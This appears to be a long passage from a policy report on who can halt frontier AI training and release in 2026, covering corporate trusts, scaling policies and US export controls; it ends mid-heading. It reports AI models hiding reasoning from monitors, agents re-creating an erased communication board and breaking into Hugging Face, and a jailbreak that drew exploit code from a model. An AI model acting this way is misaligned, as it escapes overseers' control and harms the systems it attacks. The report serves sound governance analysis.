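When the company finishes training, it has spent its whole $300 million. It has test results for the complete model and can decide whether to let its staff use it. The developer often gains most from the model at this stage, because staff can use it to help build the next one. In June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios.

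*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways a model used inside a company differs from the one customers get. The company may configure it differently, it has privileged access to internal systems, and staff use it for higher-stakes work. A misaligned model could therefore plant a flaw in its successor's code or weaken the tools that monitor it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers the danger of such "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue their own goals. A model that isn't misaligned can also pose a problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that insiders could misuse a highly capable system with nobody outside the company watching.

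For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

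That last option would protect the public from criminals who might use the model, unless they stole it. It would not prevent harm from a model that misbehaved inside the company, and it would leave a few firms in control of the most powerful systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. The evidence here is anonymous testimony about models that outsiders cannot examine, so it is hard to tell how bad the problem is.

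In practice only the company can say no at this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a pharmaceutical company, by contrast, must send American regulators its trial plans and results before and during testing, long before it sells the drug. An AI regulator could similarly require a plan for internal use and forbid connecting the model to the company's own code until an evaluator had finished agreed tests.

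### Before release

Several months later, the company wants to offer the model to the public. It now has evaluation results and its staff's experience of using the model. It may also have signed up customers and begun training a successor with the model's help, so refusing release would cost more than the original $300 million and would no longer undo everything the model has made possible.

Even when a model is finished, nobody knows everything about it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* observes that frontier models advance from week to week, while large studies of how much a model helps people do harm can take months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. Sources told Mills that some of the strongest internal models hide their reasoning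 or give monitors a misleading version of it. If this gets worse, waiting for the finished model will add less knowledge than it used to.

Release can also mean either publishing a model's weights or offering access to a model that stays on the company's servers. A government can later reverse only the second kind of release. Mark and Scher would require separate approvals for the two.

### What an early decision prevents and a late one learns

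A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the choice of stage depends on the quality of forecasts and on security. Suppose developers plan 100 models, of which 10 would turn out to be too dangerous to release. Forecasts before training lead officials to refuse 6 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Tests on finished models are more accurate, catching 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly rejecting 10% of the harmless ones. But one in five dangerous models is stolen or escapes before the tests are complete.

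| When officials decide | Dangerous models released, stolen or escaped | Harmless models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training only | 4 | 18 |
| Before release only | 2.8 | 9 |
| At both points | 1.1 | 25 |

With these figures, the late decision is better than the early one on both counts. But if companies guard their models so badly that more than a third of the dangerous ones get out before the tests are complete, deciding before training prevents more harm, even with the poor forecasts. It also prevents more harm if forecasts improve enough to catch 8 of the 10.

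Deciding at both points prevents the most harm, but it also blocks harmless models that make up a quarter of all those planned. The table probably overstates the benefit of this option too. It assumes that the tests are as likely to catch a dangerous model that the forecasters missed as any other, but forecasters and tests would both miss a danger nobody had thought of.

### Who decides at which stage

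In the arrangement closest to radiation protection, the state decides before training and the developer decides at checkpoints. A minister or legislature would approve a class of models and set conditions on security and containment, and the developer would monitor each run and stop it if necessary. This suits what each of them knows, but it works badly when a checkpoint shows a model far more capable than anyone forecast. The state's decision then no longer fits the model, and the only people who could stop the run work for a company that has already spent $120 million. The state could address this by requiring that the decision return to it whenever results fall outside the forecast range, much as the board in Salvador's licensing scheme can reconsider a run.

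The reverse would let the developer start any run and have officials decide at checkpoints whether it could continue. They would be judging a real model and would refuse fewer harmless ones. But they would have to decide quickly. If the remaining $270 million of the company's budget pays for 90 days of training, every idle day costs up to $3 million, and a 45-day wait could cost $135 million, unless the company found other work for the chips. Officials would come under pressure to let the run continue, and a partly trained model would already exist that someone could steal.

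Under joint control, a run would continue only while both the company and an outside supervisor agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a version of this in which an independent team inside each developer would have the same access as employees. The team could block any training run above a set amount of computation, the release of any model above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. Checkpoints aren't on this list, and internal use would be covered only if the test environment were defined to exclude the company's own network.

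Forecasts of particular abilities are weak, so a state that decides before training should stick to questions it can answer then. It can judge whether society should accept models of this class, and whether this company can contain and guard one. Questions about what a particular model can do should be answered at a checkpoint during reinforcement learning and again before internal use, and someone outside the company should be able to say no at both points. Approval at release would still be useful for deciding who may have access to the model and, above all, whether the company may publish its weights.

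### What makes a power to stop real

Someone can have the legal power to stop a training run but be unable to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what happened. The person who holds this control must have something to lose by not acting. If a decision cannot be reversed, that person must be able to prevent it. For the company's model, this means acting before anyone steals it or the company publishes its weights.

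They ask developers, investors and governments to say publicly who inside the organisation can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would name a person and a date, and give a number that others can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also describe a stop that someone had used or tested under independent observation, or state that there had been none. A company could meet the requirement for a tested stop by holding a drill in which the supervisor orders a halt to a real training run and times how long the engineers take to comply.

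The outside supervisor should not depend on the company for money. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay supervisors from a pooled fund and give them escalating responses, from questioning the company's managers to ordering it to stop. They take this approach from banking, but acknowledge that it can fail. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

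A supervisor also needs enough time to check each model before the developer starts the next. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review agreed in advance. It would also state which checks must be finished before the next step. If a company takes four months to build each model and the reviewers need six to check it, the company will start its next model before they finish checking the last one. Publishing both figures would show when checking was falling behind, though not whether a model is safe.

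For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their answers, because a stop that bound only one company would put it at a disadvantage. A contract among developers would come next and take effect once enough had signed, and a law would eventually follow. The researchers admit that a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad. They also concede that the theories they draw on do not prove that their measures would work, and disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

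Their proposals also assume that engineers can carry out an order to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI found even a partial stop difficult. The company erased the message board its agents used to communicate and rebuilt the service they relied on. It then resumed the evaluations, and within days the agents had set up another board.

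## Whether company boards and trusts can refuse to build

No American or European law makes a developer wait for consent before training a model, so an order to stop a training run will usually come from inside the company. Any chief executive can give that order, but stopping a run is harder when the chief executive wants to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up bodies that could overrule management, though these bodies have quite different powers.

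### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These duties allow the directors to halt a training run at shareholders' expense, but do not specify when they should.

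Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. At first the trustees could elect one of the company's five directors, and they were due to elect three in time. They also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions.

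According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October filing to go public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and no vote on most other matters. In October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

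The filing also gives the seven co-founders one jointly held share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, outside investors cannot use their votes to make Anthropic build faster or stop.

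It is less clear what happens if the founders and the trust disagree. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who hold a special class of shares with limited votes, side with them. The trust agreement is not public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the trust is least able to stop the founders and staff from building when they all want to.

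The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. In early October one of its four seats on the seven-member board was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.

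The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and the company made concessions to both. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the state would not object. OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which lets directors weigh the cost of a halt to shareholders.

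The OpenAI foundation's four-member Safety and Security Committee, chaired by computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe, Fortune (2025) reported. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), an audit by critics of the restructuring, notes that the committee also has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. This right might cover starting a training run, but OpenAI has not published the contract or said how broadly it interprets the right.

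In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. Its members are part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In September every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so most of the people checking management's decisions had already supervised them as the corporation's directors.

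### Choosing directors and stopping a model

Controlling a company through its board is slow. Suppose the company planning a training run has a trust like Anthropic's, and the trustees learn with 90 days of the run left that a checkpoint looks dangerous. They can ask the directors to act and, if the directors refuse, replace them with people who will instruct or dismiss the chief executive, but they cannot order the engineers to stop. Even if this process took only a month, a third of the remaining training time would have passed.

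Dismissing a chief executive may not work either. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its employees.

OpenAI's safety committee avoids this problem for releases, because it can hold back a model without removing anyone from their job. Anthropic's trust has only a narrow power to do this. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and may go ahead. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that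 rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

Even then, the trustees approve a risk report, not a training run. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and they cover models already in use. The trustees could therefore refuse approval after customers had begun using a model.

Google DeepMind and Meta have no publicly known trust or foundation above them. DeepMind belongs to Google, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes in its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders sought more legal independence for years, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes with less than 15% of the shares, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg. Zuckerberg could stop a training run on his own, and the other shareholders could not outvote him if he refused to stop one.

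### The pause that Anthropic promised and withdrew

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", which required stricter precautions for more dangerous models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outpaced its precautions, and this promise did not depend on what rivals did.

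The October 2024 version kept Anthropic's promise to pause but loosened the tests that could trigger a pause. Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with its own argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months. It said that fixed tests went out of date and that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also gave the company more room to conclude that it did not need to pause.

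On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that this judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

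Anthropic's explanation is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

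The version of July 2026 promises a delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could dramatically accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

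Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition is most likely to make a company cut corners. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since April it has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause. But every company is free to pause, so this adds no binding commitment.

These conditions may already matter. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

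The policy also requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The state answers that question in radiation protection, but here the company's chief executive and one of his staff answer it about a product the company sells. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably decide whether the safety arguments of all frontier developers are adequate.

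### Who can enforce the promises

OpenAI and Meta have made similar promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" and Meta said it would "stop development" if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. OpenAI's promise is in its Preparedness Framework and applies when a model reaches a "critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research.

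In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that OpenAI's strongest promise, to stop development, appears in the first but not in the second, which California can enforce with fines. The second also applies largely to models that OpenAI offers to outside users.

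Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, but it does not need the trust's consent. The company uses separate documents to meet SB 53's requirements.

| Commitment | Who must keep it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional delays in Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its own management and board |
| Halt clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its own management and board, and perhaps the safety committee |
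| Duty to consider only the mission on safety | Directors of OpenAI's corporation | The attorneys general who negotiated it |
| Safety committee's right of approval | OpenAI's corporation | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Frameworks published under SB 53 | Each large developer | California's attorney general |

California's law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes a halt clause into its official framework risks a fine if it later breaks the clause, and it can avoid that risk by leaving the clause out. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring a halt clause in every framework, but they would then have to define when the clause applied.

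### Two halts in 2026

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to Axios, and restricted it to selected organisations for about nine weeks. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up sales during those weeks, and defenders gained time to repair their software. But the company had already built Mythos. Holding the model back until it had better safeguards was optimisation, and the company never decided that such a model should not exist.

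OpenAI came closer to refusing to build. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work during the pause.

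OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), it said it wanted more evidence from smaller experiments that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. It had begun to isolate its test environments better and to require automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning during much of their training. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

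OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August, but OpenAI did not say that the restart depended on their approval. OpenAI said that the safety committee would oversee the company's own investigation. The public record does not show whether the committee ordered the pause or approved the restart.

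The halt clause seems to have had some effect, because OpenAI also slowed down as Astra approached the critical level in hacking. But the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for a model at that level. OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level, but by September it had classified Astra as critical without doing so. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising. A promise to stop until safeguards are in place does little if the company can choose the safeguards when it wants to resume.

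Engineers on duty, far below the board, can act much faster than any trust or committee. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI's new procedure makes pausing the default for the most severe kind of alert. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

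### Why neither company wants to stop first

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to stop training more capable models for a year. The invented scores below show how much each company values each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 1 less than if both continued, which is 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

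If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the position of the AI companies in 2026.

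Much of what the companies said that year fits the table. "Pacing the Frontier", which employees signed, says that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for withdrawing its promise. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

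But if the leaders believe their own warnings, the scores may be wrong. Dario Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). A chief executive who thinks the next model might escape control should have little desire to be the only one building it. If continuing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, each company would prefer to stop as long as it knew the other would too.

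In this second version, the outcome depends on how much each company trusts the other to stop. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will stop, A can expect 3*p* from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from continuing, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than one half. With the original scores, A can expect 1 + 3*p* from continuing, which is always more than 3*p*, so no amount of trust makes stopping the better choice. The companies would need a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips, that lowered their scores for continuing by more than 1.

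David Sacks has advised the companies to agree to stop. That could work in the second version if antitrust law allowed it, but in the first version each company would have a reason to break the agreement. Public statements suggest that the leaders see themselves in the second version, while Anthropic's business plan looks more like the first. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Agreement is harder in either version with five or more serious competitors, because one company that carries on can make the agreement fail.

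### Setting an example and letting outsiders check

A leading company can stop briefly and stay ahead, although the table treats stopping as all or nothing. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and still released a flagship model soon afterwards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) records that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. A company that is three months ahead could use one of those months for safety work and keep its lead, but it could not keep that lead if it stopped indefinitely.

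A company can also change what people expect of its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause, and by 2025 OpenAI and Meta had halt clauses too, although nobody can show that they were following Anthropic. Withdrawing such a promise can lower those expectations, as Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's withdrawal suggests.

In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, including the right to publish without its editorial control. In October, it said that six METR staff had this access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

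Embedded evaluators could tell the public whether a company had stopped a training run or only renamed it. They could also notice a broken promise months before the next risk report. But they cannot order a halt, and unlike bank examiners, they have no regulator behind them that can. Redactions also limit what the public learns. When METR reported on Anthropic's rate of progress in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

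Evaluators may be most useful when a company's promise depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic will delay in some circumstances if it has strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards, but companies do not normally show each other such evidence. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both agreed, it could confirm to each that the other had stopped, or had adequate safeguards, without passing on technical secrets. Such confirmation could raise *p* above one half in the second version of the game. Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese developers would still be outside the arrangement.

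## How the United States government used its power over models in 2026

A government can order a company to stop, which evaluators inside the company cannot do. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models from users worldwide within hours, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Officials then influenced when OpenAI released its next model and who could use it first. These events are the best evidence so far of how the US government would use the power to approve models.

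### A voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

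An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which industry representatives said would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed order also rules out the FDA-style approval that some officials had suggested, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

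Trump cited only the general powers of the presidency and no statute on AI. Those powers let a president direct agencies but not force a private company to hand over a model, so the framework more or less had to be voluntary. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The framework is also narrow, because its test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

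### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

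At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person used either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

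Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, as Just Security explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

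Both grounds require an export. Someone abroad who types a question to Fable 5 gets an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's reading "a considerable stretch" and finds that the government's sanctions powers would have been an even worse fit.

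Rozenshtein (2026), in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. He argued that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology, even if access to the model does not. But he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves, not particular kinds of answer. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down.

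The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, defending the government's decision, said that Amazon's method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

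If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used something else. Lutnick could answer that officials had to decide before anyone had done those tests, and that 18 days without a model do less damage than a successful attack on a power grid. But the withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to find and fix flaws.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if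 Anthropic broke these promises or if "circumstances change".

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Officials approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, and the eligibility criteria were unclear.

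OpenAI said publicly that this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

No known law required OpenAI to wait, but its executives had just watched Lutnick take two models away from Anthropic, a competitor. That probably does not fully explain why OpenAI waited, because a source told Axios that the company had been discussing the release with officials since before Lutnick acted.

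In July the administration went further. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these early users. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and repair software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving who gets access to new models. The June order provides for a clearinghouse and for choosing partners together, but both were supposed to be voluntary.

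A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But when the controls on Anthropic ended, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The official's denial is accurate about the law, at least for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could legally have refused, but it is hard to believe as an account of how the two companies came to release their models.

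### Why analysts call this licensing

Within a week of the letter to Anthropic, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Lutnick as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let officials set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public may have it. He also argues that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat the next request as an order.

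In October, Conner (2026) again called the result a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Conner wrote both articles, so they are not independent support for each other. However, lawyers at Spencer Fane, writing for corporate clients, also concluded that the threat of criminal penalties made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

These events did not legally contradict the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement, although Conner sees a stark contradiction. Trump stated only that one section of the order does not authorise licensing, and Lutnick relied on export law, which the order did not change. The promise therefore never protected developers from a licence requirement under another power. But it misled anyone who read it as a description of how the government would behave. China's written rules similarly describe a filing that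 works as an approval in practice.

None of these decisions determined whether a developer could train a model. Anthropic was free to train a successor throughout the 18 days, and OpenAI had already built GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to limit the launch. The letter to Anthropic did restrict internal use by barring the company's foreign employees from both models. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The rule was based on employees' nationality rather than on what the model might do inside the company, so it did not protect against a model attacking its developer's own systems.

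Officials decided on one company's product at a time, which is closest to what radiation protection calls authorisation. Nobody in government weighed the benefits and harms of having such models at all.

### Measured against a radiation authority

Emma Reynolds's department consulted the public on the Rolls-Royce reactor application before she found the reactor justified. She then published her reasons, and Parliament considered the decision. Anyone with important new evidence can ask for a review. The American decisions of 2026 did much worse on each of these points.

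| What a radiation authority provides | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | The framework finished in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None, either for imposing the controls or for lifting them | None | Unpublished, and the hacking test is classified |
| Stated reasons | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without technical details | Security concerns, known through press reports | No published explanation of its contents |
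| Consultation | Private talks with Anthropic; no notice to its customers | Private talks with OpenAI | Large companies have read it; open-source developers were mostly left out |
| Route of appeal | None in the letters, though a customer went to court | No formal order to appeal against | The June order creates no enforceable rights |

The government never explained its emergency order in any detail. It could not fairly be expected to consult the public first, and a nuclear regulator can also halt work before explaining why, but an emergency excuses a delay of only days. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick, including Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against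 the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and whether it had followed the notice procedure in the law it was relying on. A radiation authority would be expected to answer most of these questions in the decision itself.

Officials had two months to write the framework, so the emergency excuse does not apply to it. They finished it on 1 August and did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework released. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its complaint, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), alleges that officials are applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities". The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release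 information about the framework in early November.

Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. If so, it presumably leaves out open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse.

Officials have a good reason to keep some of the framework secret. If they published the hacking test, developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But officials could keep the test classified and still publish a threshold of computation or capability, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Without a published threshold, the company planning the training run must ask the government whether its model is covered.

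The secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to rule out favouritism or retaliation. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court since early in the year over being designated a "supply chain risk", and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models that were about as good at hacking. Officials may have had strong evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, but they did not publish it.

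### Who in government can test a model

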